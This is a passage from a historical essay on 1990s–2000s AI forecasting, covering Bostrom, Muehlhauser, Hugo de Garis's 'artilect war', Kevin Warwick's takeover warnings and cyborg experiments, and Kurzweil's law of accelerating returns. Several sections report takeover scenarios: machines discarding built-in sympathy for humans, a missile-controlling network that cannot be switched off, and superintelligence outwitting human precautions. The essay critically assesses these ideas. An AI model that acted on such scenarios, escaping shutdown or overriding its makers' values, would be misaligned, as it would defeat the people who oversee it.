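Bostrom rounded this down to 100 quadrillion operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion, and he projected the speed of later supercomputers from that number.

| | Lower bound, from Moravec | Upper bound, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|
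| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 100 quadrillion |
| Date if speed doubles every 12 months | 2004 | 2015 |
| Date if speed doubles every 18 months | 2008 | 2024 |

The hardware reached the predicted speeds on time. Bostrom reported in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 100 quadrillion operations per second in 2018. But neither machine was a mind, and Bostrom's estimate for the software was much weaker. He called it a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012.

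Bostrom also quoted Moravec's claim that AI had disappointed people because its computers were too slow, an explanation McCarthy had disputed in 1976. The paper relies on Moravec for both its earliest date and its reply to sceptics.

Unlike Moravec, Bostrom treated control as an open question. He wrote that it was contentious whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligences would not harm people, and that development might continue without such a guarantee, partly because some people do not think the gradual displacement of humans by machines is necessarily bad. That description fits Moravec. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had outlined only the case in favour, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

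By then, members of the list disagreed about control. In December 1998 Bostrom (1998) argued there for giving a superintelligence a particular set of values, which Yudkowsky thought was exactly the wrong approach. Other members dismissed the danger. When Molloy posted the interview with Moravec in November 2001, his signature listed malevolent AI among "useless hypotheses".

### Ideas, prestige and readers

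The central ideas came from Moravec, who had described uploading and machine successors in the 1970s, more than a decade before the movement existed. Bostrom took Moravec's numbers directly. The movement's influence on Moravec is easiest to see in economics. He responded to Hanson's criticism with a franker forecast in 1993, and Hanson's example prompted the 1998 model.

A new journal edited by little-known enthusiasts had an obvious reason to want a Carnegie Mellon professor as its first author. There is less evidence that his position made members believe him, since they argued with him much as they did with one another. They also had their own ways of ranking people. In July 1993 the list had a make-believe exchange for trading shares in people's reputations. Shares under a symbol that seems to stand for Finney had last sold for five times the price of Drexler's, but very few shares changed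 hands, so the prices are weak evidence of what members thought.

Moravec gained readers for a book that his publisher had dropped. Leitl (1997), in *FYI:psychoceramics*, forwarded to the Extropians a review of the unpublished book by Tom Easton, a columnist for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Easton had shelved the review when Bantam cancelled the book, and had just posted it to another list, whose name is a joke about crackpots. That November Bostrom (1997), in *Re*, urged another member, Alexander Chislenko, to discuss the response he had written after reading the manuscript. In May 2000 Hanson (2000), in *Re*, was still recommending Moravec to the list. He singled out a passage in which Moravec argued that anyone who lives long enough will have to change in ways they did not choose, which was close to what Hanson had predicted for uploads.

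### Who made the forecasts

The circle around the list later had a large effect on the record of AI predictions. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists supplied 5, all before 1971. A tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s supplied 18, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those 46 forecasts are 71% of the 65. Muehlhauser counts 29 other forecasts, but a total of 65 leaves only 19. If 29 is correct, the total is 75 and the share falls to 61%.

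He defined the 1990s futurists as people who met on lists such as the Extropians', or who regularly spoke or corresponded with several people who did. Moravec could qualify under the second part. Kruel's group was more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the veteran AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

The finding covers only the people in this collection and is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original set, and Muehlhauser warned that people with other contacts, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

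The forecasts are also not all independent, because Bostrom's dates came partly from Moravec. For 1971 to 1992, the search found only three individual forecasts, all based on trends in computing power. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz.

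## Roboticists who forecast machine war or takeover in the 1990s

Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians' list about Hugo de Garis, a researcher in Japan whose view of the future somewhat resembled Moravec's. De Garis had told *Wired* that some people would want to build superintelligent machines, even as replacements for humanity, and that others would oppose them. In March 1997 Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, published a book predicting that machines would take over the world. Moravec expected a largely peaceful succession, but de Garis predicted a war that would kill billions of people, and Warwick predicted that machines would enslave humans.

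### A billion neurons by 2001

De Garis, an Australian with degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, was about 40 when he left the computer industry to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels. He used genetic algorithms, which improve a design by imitating natural selection. In one experiment he wanted 16 artificial neurons to make a pair of simulated stick legs walk. Every neuron connected to itself and to all the others, which made 256 connections. With 8 bits for the strength of each connection, a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, explains the method:

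1. Generate 100 random strings and build a network from each one.
2. Let each network control the legs, and measure how far they walk.
3. Discard the strings that did worst and copy the ones that did best.
4. Flip a few bits in the copies at random, swap sections between pairs of strings, and start again from step 2.

After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked. De Garis then planned to evolve many small networks, each with its own job, and join them into an artificial brain. But his computer was too slow, and the simulation already lagged with a dozen networks. In 1992 an engineer told him about a type of chip he could rewire as often as he liked with a string of bits. De Garis realised he could evolve that string too, and test the circuits at hardware speed.

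In 1993 he moved to ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, and announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most neural network researchers at the time used tens or hundreds of neurons, and by his own account they laughed at him.

Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine, a special computer for the project. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe the design in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. Each small network, or module, would grow inside a cube of 13,824 cells, with branches spreading from neurons in random positions. The machine would grow and test tens of thousands of versions of a module in about a second. An older machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes for one module, so a brain of 10,000 modules would have taken it about 500 days.

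The brain was to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, with a camera, microphones, touch sensors and 22 motors. A radio link would connect the kitten to its brain, according to Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*.

In a 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. By December 1998 his team was planning for 40 million at most. In early 2001 he gave the figure as 75 million, calling it "only one order of magnitude off". But 75 million was the machine's capacity, and nobody had yet designed a brain to use it. De Garis admitted that he had no artificial brain to show and that some journalists were getting impatient.

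The team did evolve single modules, at first in software. One computed "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and scored 240 out of a possible 256. Another worked as a timer. The most ambitious module distinguished a line moving down a 12-by-12 grid from random flashes, as some cells in a cat's visual system do. It produced 35 more pulses for the line. The researchers did not know how this circuit worked, and they accepted that evolution would give them better engineering but less scientific understanding.

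Much of the delay was bad luck. The chip's manufacturer stopped selling it, so Korkin had to buy the remaining stock and test it himself. He did not finish debugging the machines until mid-2000. By then ATR had decided to let about two thirds of de Garis's research division go, and de Garis had left for a laboratory in Brussels. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Ben Goertzel's website, de Garis said that people still had no idea how the brain works and that "our present tools are too primitive" for real AI.

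### Artilects, Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis predicted a struggle over such machines before he had a laboratory to build them in. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for *AI Magazine*, he called them artilects, short for artificial intellects, and asked for a world conference about them. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a philosophy paper written in May 1989, he named the two sides Cosmists, who would want artilects to evolve freely and spread through the cosmos, and Terras (later Terrans), who would want humans to remain dominant on Earth. The paper cites AI researchers such as David Waltz and Donald Michie, but not Moravec or Vinge. It does not cite Good either, although its subtitle refers to the "Ultra Intelligent Machine".

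In the 1990 paper, de Garis also explains why he did not expect artilects to stay obedient. He thought they would improve themselves by making random changes and keeping the good ones. A machine needs a standard to judge each change, but if it changes its highest standard, it has nothing higher to judge the result by. De Garis suspected that survival would become the only test left, as in biology. Any sympathy for humans that the designers had built in could then disappear. This argument assumes that the machine would be willing to experiment on its highest goal, but a machine that wanted to protect people would have a good reason to leave that goal alone.

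By 2008 de Garis had worked out the forecast in more detail. *The Artilect War*, a conference paper that shares its title with his book, multiplies neurons, connections and signalling rates, much as Bostrom had in 1998, and puts the speed of the brain at 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A handheld computer could then process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits per second, and one the size of an asteroid 10<sup>52</sup>, a trillion trillion trillion times as fast as the brain. Memory chips were nowhere near one bit per atom in 2020. The comparison also measures only how fast the parts switch. De Garis conceded that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's speed but far from intelligent, and he relied on future neuroscience to supply what was missing.

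The path to war would start with household robots getting cleverer each year. Their owners would begin to ask where this would end, and political parties would form over the question. Assassinations of company bosses and attacks on robot factories would follow. The Terrans would see that they had to strike before the artilects became too powerful to defeat, and would try to exterminate the Cosmists. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves.

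De Garis estimated the number of deaths by extending a graph of major wars. He put the Napoleonic wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and concluded that a major war in the late twenty-first century would kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". Three wars are very little evidence for a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Even a reliable trend could not show that people would fight a war over artilects.

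De Garis also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably more sympathetic to them than most, so the public may be much less divided.

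### Why de Garis wanted to build them

In 2001 de Garis wrote that he was publicly a Terran, because he was trying to raise the alarm, but that "privately I'm Cosmist". He thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects. He imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures, which would have meant no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Larger creatures were bad for the many bacteria they ate, but he thought their evolution was clearly worth it. Artilects might similarly produce things that people are too stupid to appreciate, he argued, and a Cosmist would value one artilect as highly as a trillion trillion humans.

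Extinction is bad for people because, unlike bacteria, they have plans and love their children, and the comparison leaves this out. De Garis also could not know whether artilects would create anything of value, since by his own account humans could not recognise it.

He took the opposing argument seriously. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He still thought it was too early to stop. He expected human-level AI to take decades, and in the meantime robots could free people from dull and dangerous work. He thought humanity could use that time to debate the question and, if most people wished, stop the Cosmists before they got too far. This plan is hard to reconcile with his own forecast, in which economic and military competition make the machines almost impossible to stop. He wrote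 that he would probably die peacefully in bed, but that his grandchildren would probably die in the war.

Most surviving criticisms of de Garis come from his own book. Some colleagues accused him of assuming that enough memory and speed would produce intelligence. He replied that nature already builds intelligent, conscious brains out of molecules, so science would eventually learn to do the same. When he tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write about the ethics of artilects, Singer answered that he was unsure whether to place the ideas under "total flake" or "genius ahead of his time".

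### *March of the Machines*

Warwick's book came out on 6 March 1997, and the next day he summarised it in *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article for a newspaper read by British academics. Warwick (1997) argued that humans rule the Earth only because they are the most intelligent things on it, and that machines would become more intelligent, whether or not they were ever conscious as people are. A network that ran the banks could do only limited damage, but a country might give one control of its missiles. That network might decide to fire first, and a country that switched off its own network would be defenceless. Warwick concluded that people must be ready for a life of slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets".

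*Life* had printed a similar argument about the off switch in 1970. Warwick added a date for human-level robot intelligence that was much earlier than most researchers would have accepted. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), robots had the brainpower of a wasp and could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. Tech Monitor reported that he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science it could happen within fifteen, but robots did not reach human intelligence by either date.

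His main evidence was the Seven Dwarfs, a group of small wheeled robots with ultrasonic sensors. They learned to avoid obstacles, looked for a charging station when their power ran low, and signalled to one another. Salon (1999) described them following a leader that had already learned not to bump into walls. It reported that in 1998 one of them became the first robot to train another without human help.

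*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), the computer scientist A. M. Andrew's review of a revised edition of the book, appeared in the journal *Kybernetes*. Andrew had some sympathy for the warning and thought that building real robots could teach researchers things that simulations miss. But he noted that Warwick mostly treated intelligence as the power to dominate, which makes it almost true by definition that more intelligent machines would dominate people. He also thought Warwick was wrong to compare machines with people alone, because in a conflict people would have loyal machines on their side. Andrew judged that Warwick was "jumping the gun" about a deliberate takeover, and worried more that people would come to depend on machines that then failed.

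### From takeover to cyborgs

In 1997 Warwick wanted an international treaty to stop the spread of dangerous machines. He soon proposed another solution, that people should become cyborgs. Warwick (2000), in *Cyborg 1.0*, wrote that he was born human but that "this was an accident of fate". He had forecast that machines would overtake people because they would be more intelligent, and that nobody would be able to switch them off. If so, people could keep up only by adding machinery to themselves. Motherboard's *The Cyborg Kevin Warwick Is the World's First Human Robot Hybrid* reports that he was certain people would otherwise fall behind the robots they were building.

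On 24 August 1998, Kevin Warwick's doctor put a glass capsule containing a chip and a coil under the skin of Warwick's left arm, where it stayed for nine days, according to EBSCO's *Kevin Warwick Becomes First Human Being to Have Microchip Implanted*. The chip sent an identifying signal to antennas around his department, and a computer used the signal to greet him at the entrance, open his laboratory door and switch on the lights. The chip had no connection to his nerves, so a card in his pocket could have done the same job. Radford (1998) noted in *Cyborg scientist opens a door to the future* that smart cards, smart buildings and silicon implants were all old ideas.

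The second experiment was much more ambitious. On 14 March 2002 surgeons inserted an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm. Selim and Drinkell (2002), in *The Bionic Connection*, describe 22 wires running from it under the skin. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003), in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, report three main results:

- Blindfolded, Warwick received signals from force and slip sensors on an artificial hand and used the implant to make the hand grip an unseen object with suitable force.
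- From New York, he controlled the artificial hand in Reading over the internet.
- He steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand.

Warwick's response to the signals improved considerably during the trial, which suggests he was learning to interpret them. Surgeons removed the array after three months because the connection through his skin was wearing out. Tests found no lasting harm. Warwick was the only subject and the lead author, so the experiment shows that such a link can work but not how well it would work for other people.

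Experts in medical bioengineering had already dismissed the project in New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002), and one said it would contribute nothing to neuroscience. This was too harsh about the medical side, given the results with the hand and the wheelchair. It is fairer about the larger ambition, which Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes as outwitting superintelligent machines, because a link that carries signals to and from a hand does not make anyone think better. Moravec had rejected robot bodies for human brains for much the same reason.

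De Garis thought the cyborg plan was naive even if the technology worked, because it would prevent a conflict only if everybody changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could have trillions of times the brain's computing capacity. If a mother added one to her baby's brain, the child would use only about a trillionth of its capacity for human thoughts. In his view, she would have replaced her baby with an artilect in human disguise, and Terrans would hate it as much as any other artilect.

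### The Christmas lectures

The dispute over Warwick peaked when the Royal Institution chose him to give its 2000 Christmas lectures, a series Michael Faraday started in 1825 to explain science to young people. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) objected on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers, calling Warwick and Penrose "computologers", who drew on computer science as astrologers draw on astronomy. The committee believed that most AI researchers agreed with neither Penrose's claim that computers would never be intelligent nor Warwick's claim that they would soon rule the world. It did not want to silence Warwick, but it called his influence through the lectures a danger to the public's perception of science.

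Mark Bishop, a colleague in Warwick's department, raised another objection. According to The Register's *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts* (2000), he planned a talk at Reading arguing that computers cannot become conscious. This would not have refuted Warwick's argument about a takeover, because Warwick had written in 1997 that machines could surpass people without human consciousness.

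Times Higher Education reported that some scientists called Warwick a "buffoon" and that he was unfazed. A parent who had attended every lecture and found them balanced defended him in a letter to the publication. Warwick used his book *I, Cyborg* to answer the charge that he had published few scientific papers. According to a review copied on jmason.ie (2002), he listed his academic output in "almost excruciating detail", then spoiled the effect by returning to the subject of humanity's enslavement.

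### Laboratory results and extrapolation

De Garis's forecast was almost entirely extrapolation. He had published its main parts four years before the ATR project began, and he wrote that others would build an artificial brain if he failed, so the project could not have disproved the forecast. The project's results support only his expectation that artilects would be unpredictable because engineers would evolve them. His line detector was a small example of a circuit that worked although its makers could not explain it.

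Warwick's forecast was more closely tied to laboratory work because he offered his robots as evidence, but they showed only that simple machines can learn and pass on what they have learned. He still had to extrapolate from a wasp's intelligence to a human's, and Andrew noted that Warwick acknowledged in the book an enormous gulf between the robots and any machine that could threaten people. The implant results were stronger and appeared in a medical journal, but they concerned the control of artificial limbs rather than a contest with superintelligent machines.

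De Garis went on to Utah and then to China, where in 2008 he began a four-year project to build a brain of 15,000 modules, less than half the number planned for the kitten. He also advised a company of Goertzel's. He retired in 2010 and is now in his late seventies. Warwick left Reading for Coventry University in 2014 and became its deputy vice-chancellor for research, a post he no longer holds.

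## Ray Kurzweil from inventor to Google

Ray Kurzweil used extrapolation to run companies before he used it, as de Garis and Warwick did, to predict humanity's future. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he recalled studying technology trends to "catch the wave at the right time" with his own products. A new product takes years to develop, so an inventor often has to design it around parts that nobody can buy yet.

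### Reading machines, synthesizers and speech

Kurzweil grew up in Queens, New York, and studied at MIT, where Minsky mentored him. In 1976 his company unveiled the Kurzweil Reading Machine, which read printed pages aloud to blind people. A scanner made an image of the page, software recognised the letters, and a synthesizer spoke the words. Earlier software could read only a few typefaces. The byline of *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) credits him as principal developer of the first program that could read any ordinary typeface.

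The musician Stevie Wonder bought one of the first machines. Conversations with Wonder led Kurzweil to start a synthesizer company, whose K250 of 1984 convincingly imitated a grand piano. Another of his companies, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, sold speech recognition software. He later recalled that the previous version of a program sold for about a quarter of the price of the newest one, and that the company couldn't even give away the version before that. This convinced him that competition would keep making machines more intelligent, whatever anyone thought about the final result.

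President Bill Clinton gave Kurzweil the 1999 National Medal of Technology for these inventions.

### The books

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with machines more intelligent than people, and Kurzweil later wrote that he had found it hard to see beyond that point. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) went further. It described human-level AI by 2029, people who live on as software, and, according to the press profile *Kurzweil’s law* (2001), emotional computers that demand civil rights. The profile announced another book for the following year, but *The Singularity Is Near* did not appear until 2005. It dated the singularity to 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

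Kurzweil set out the argument in a 2001 essay, in which he promised readers $40 trillion if they understood it. He meant that share prices would triple if everyone accepted his view of growth. On the Extropians' list that February, a member signing as Hal, almost certainly Finney, called it "a pretty good essay". Molloy posted the full text there in case it disappeared from the internet.

### The law of accelerating returns

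In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that no single technology improves forever. A new method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched S. But engineers use the products of one method to develop the next. When one S-curve flattens, another takes over from a higher starting point, and the combined curve keeps rising.

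Kurzweil counted five methods of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

His mathematical model starts with two assumptions. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives faster computers, and faster computers help engineers to add to that knowledge:

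V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Together the equations give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much there already is. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time.

Kurzweil then added N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = bNV, so each doubling now takes less time than the one before. He called this double exponential growth. The essay's solution contains a mistake, because its final formula simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which grows more slowly than a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, has the correct form.

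To fit the model to history, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He found that the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is roughly:

10<sup>(6 × 3.4<sup>x</sup> − 11)</sup>, where x = (year − 1900) ÷ 100

For 2023, x is 1.23, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. 3.4<sup>1.23</sup> is about 4.505.
2. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03.
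3. $1,000 should therefore buy about 10<sup>16.03</sup>, or 11 quadrillion, calculations per second.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. That was 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. The formula reaches Kurzweil's estimate before the end of 2023, the year he gave.

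Kurzweil did not think the exact estimate of the brain's complexity mattered much. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a thousandfold would add only nine years to his forecast, and an error of a billionfold only twenty-six. His reply is correct if computing keeps accelerating, but it covers only the hardware, which he agreed was not enough.

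### Testing the law

Computing kept getting cheaper after 2001, but the acceleration did not continue. Under the formula, computing per dollar doubles every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2023. The home graphics card that matched Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain by 2025 cost about $2,000, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. Its speed is about 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure, which implies a doubling roughly every 20 months since 2000. Such cards do the rougher arithmetic of neural networks perhaps 20 or 30 times faster, and Kurzweil had said that his figures after 2000 assumed this kind of calculation. Using the faster speed reduces the doubling time to about 15 months, still no shorter than in 2000.

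The difference matters more for later dates. If computing had kept growing at the rate the formula gives for 2000, $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains in about 2067, rather than in 2049, Kurzweil's date.

The evidence for acceleration in computing depends on which machines are on the graph. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil described a smooth progression from the 1890 census onward, with no visible effect from the Depression or the world wars. However, the economist William Nordhaus, using a larger collection of machines, found a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic computers arrived. A single jump from slow to fast growth can look like steady acceleration if one curve is fitted to both periods, but it gives no reason to expect growth to speed up again.

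Kurzweil also applied the law to the whole history of life and technology, from cells to the wheel to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between events. This choice of events is harder to defend, because people remember recent changes in more detail. A scholar in 1500 could have made a similar list, with many inventions from the previous two centuries and hardly any from the Stone Age.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, compiled one of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he objected that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. He fitted an S-curve to the milestones and concluded that the rate of change was already near its peak and would decline.

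Kurzweil's chain of S-curves doesn't fully answer this, since the combined curve could itself be a larger S-curve. He accepted that matter and energy must eventually limit computing, but thought this would not happen in the twenty-first century. So he and Modis disagreed mainly about how far away the limit was. Past data are a poor guide to that distance because an S-curve at a tenth of its final height is still growing at 90% of the exponential rate.

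Projecting acceleration has an awkward precedent. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from how fast coal output doubled. He extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### A singularity that people can see beyond

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin once a machine could design better machines. In Kurzweil's account, progress has been accelerating since the first cells, and people take part in it throughout. Reaching the singularity therefore does not depend on one decisive invention, although he did expect machines to "soar past" people soon after matching them.

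Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge's claim that nobody could foresee what would follow the singularity. He thought people could already make meaningful statements about life after it, and that they would understand more as they merged with their technology. He believed the minds that emerged would still belong to human civilisation.

Kurzweil also did not expect progress to become infinite. The appendix to his 2005 book considers a rule under which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square and so reaches infinity at a definite date. If it starts at 1 and would become infinite after one year, it reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 10 after about eleven. Kurzweil rejected this rule because matter and energy seem to be finite. He used "singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that it would look like a break in history.

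The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The number comes from the price of computing. If $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains, a trillion dollars a year buys a billion times as much. By his own formula and his 2005 estimate for the brain, computing does not reach that price until late 2048. The calculation also treats computing capacity as intelligence.

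Fisher and Severini report that many critics accuse Kurzweil of arguing from religion. He extends his law back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. When documentary makers asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." In the 2001 essay he called freeing the mind from its biological limits a spiritual quest, but insisted that he based his forecasts on economics and measured trends. The hardware forecasts can be judged without the theology, but his belief that the outcome would be good is harder to separate from it, because he regarded evolution as the purpose of life.

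### Old Ray and new Ray

Kurzweil called mind uploading "downloading". One method would be to freeze a dying person's brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every connection. He preferred sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, and expected this to be possible by about 2030. He also thought scientists could map every relevant detail of a human brain by then. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

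Like Moravec, Kurzweil noted that the atoms in a body are always changing and only the pattern persists, like the shape of water flowing around rocks. But he saw a problem that Moravec had dismissed. If someone copied him while he slept, he would still wake up as the old Ray. If he were then told that nobody needed his old brain any more, he would not agree that he lived on in the copy.

Replacing the brain gradually seems to avoid this problem, because there is never a second Ray. Kurzweil argued that the result is still the same as copying him and then killing him, because the original brain is gone and a machine has its pattern. Yet biology also gradually replaces the material in a person's body, and nobody thinks they die of it. Kurzweil left the puzzle unsolved, which is more candid than Moravec's confidence but a poor basis for undergoing the procedure.

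He still called the result "a form of immortality", as long as people kept backups and moved their minds to new formats before the old ones became unreadable. He gave the example of trying to read a magnetic tape from a 1970 minicomputer.

Kurzweil also hoped to keep his body alive long enough to have the choice. He wrote two books on longevity with the physician Terry Grossman. His plan relies on medicine eventually adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but even in the best-performing countries life expectancy has historically risen by only about three months a year. In June 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported that Kurzweil thought ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade.

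### What Kurzweil says about danger

Kurzweil is famous as an optimist, but in 2001 he wrote that progress would become so fast it would "literally get out of our control". He warned, among other things, that a student laboratory might soon be able to make a pathogen more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that tiny robots that copied themselves without limit could destroy all living things. He also warned that a government or terrorist could put robots in the water supply to watch or control people's thoughts.

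The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed giving up whole fields of research. Kurzweil objected that this would deny treatment to the sick and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the wild. Another safeguard would make each tiny robot get its copying instructions from a secure central computer, whose owners could withhold them.

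Kurzweil took some comfort from the success of defences against computer viruses, which had kept the damage far below the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond even more seriously to a deadly threat. But programmers improved those defences by studying attacks that everyone survived, and people might not get a second chance to defend themselves against a plague or a hostile superintelligence.

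Much less of the essay is about superintelligence itself. Kurzweil expected superhuman minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological, using a trivial part of their power to meet those people's needs. He gave little reason for this beyond the minds' human origins, which left the same gap in his argument as in Moravec's. In the 2005 book he conceded that absolute protection against unfriendly AI was impossible, since a greater intelligence would find ways around a lesser one's precautions. He hoped that AI would absorb good values from the society that made it. The 2024 book has a chapter on peril, but he did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as he thought the letter was too vague to be practical.

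### Singularity University and Google

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies but was not an accredited university. Google was an early sponsor. In 2012 Singularity University acquired the Singularity Institute's name and annual conference, so the institute had to find a new name the following year.

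Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. He had just published *How to Create a Mind*, in which he described the outer layer of the brain as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. The lowest detect simple features such as the strokes of a letter, and higher ones combine these into letters, words and ideas. Kurzweil had asked Larry Page, Google's chief executive, to invest in a company based on this theory, but Page persuaded him to develop it at Google instead.

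Kurzweil's team at Google worked on language. In 2017 it gave Gmail's mobile apps a more efficient version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. A year later it released Talk to Books, which answered questions with passages from more than 100,000 books, selecting the passages by meaning instead of keyword. These products were useful, but a different group at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

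Google had good reasons to hire Kurzweil, a pioneer of text and speech recognition, whatever it thought of his prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. But its support for Singularity University, which he co-founded, shows that its interest in him went beyond his work on email features.

### The record of predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil scored 147 predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009. He judged 127 of them, or 86%, correct or essentially correct, and only 3 wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to judge the same set of forecasts, and they rated fewer than half as true. A larger group of volunteers rated about a quarter of the forecasts for 2019 as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false.

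Part of the gap comes from how the judges read the wording. If Kurzweil predicted that a device would be common, he can count the forecast as correct once shops sell the device, while a stricter judge requires that most people use it. The volunteers had less reason to be generous than he did, but neither score accounts for how difficult each forecast was.

The 2001 essay has several claims that are easier to check:

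| Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Share prices get a strong lift over the next several years | US shares fell until October 2002 and regained their January 2001 level in 2006 |
| Supercomputers do 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| Computers read and model documents on their own during the 2010s, then read the world's literature | Broadly right, with large language models by about 2020 |
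| $1,000 buys 20 quadrillion calculations a second around 2023 | Not reached by 2025 |

The forecast about reading is the most impressive, because few people in 2001 expected it so soon. But Kurzweil thought copying the brain's design was the most promising route to human-level software, and the companies that built large language models did not do this.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and with people and tries to tell which is the computer. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the $20,000 stake to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that human understanding depends on having a body, feelings and experience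 of the world, which a computer cannot get from text. Kurzweil expected knowledge of the brain to supply what computers lacked.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A session must include at least three such trials, but the rules don't make clear how many the computer must pass.

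In 2014 Warwick announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

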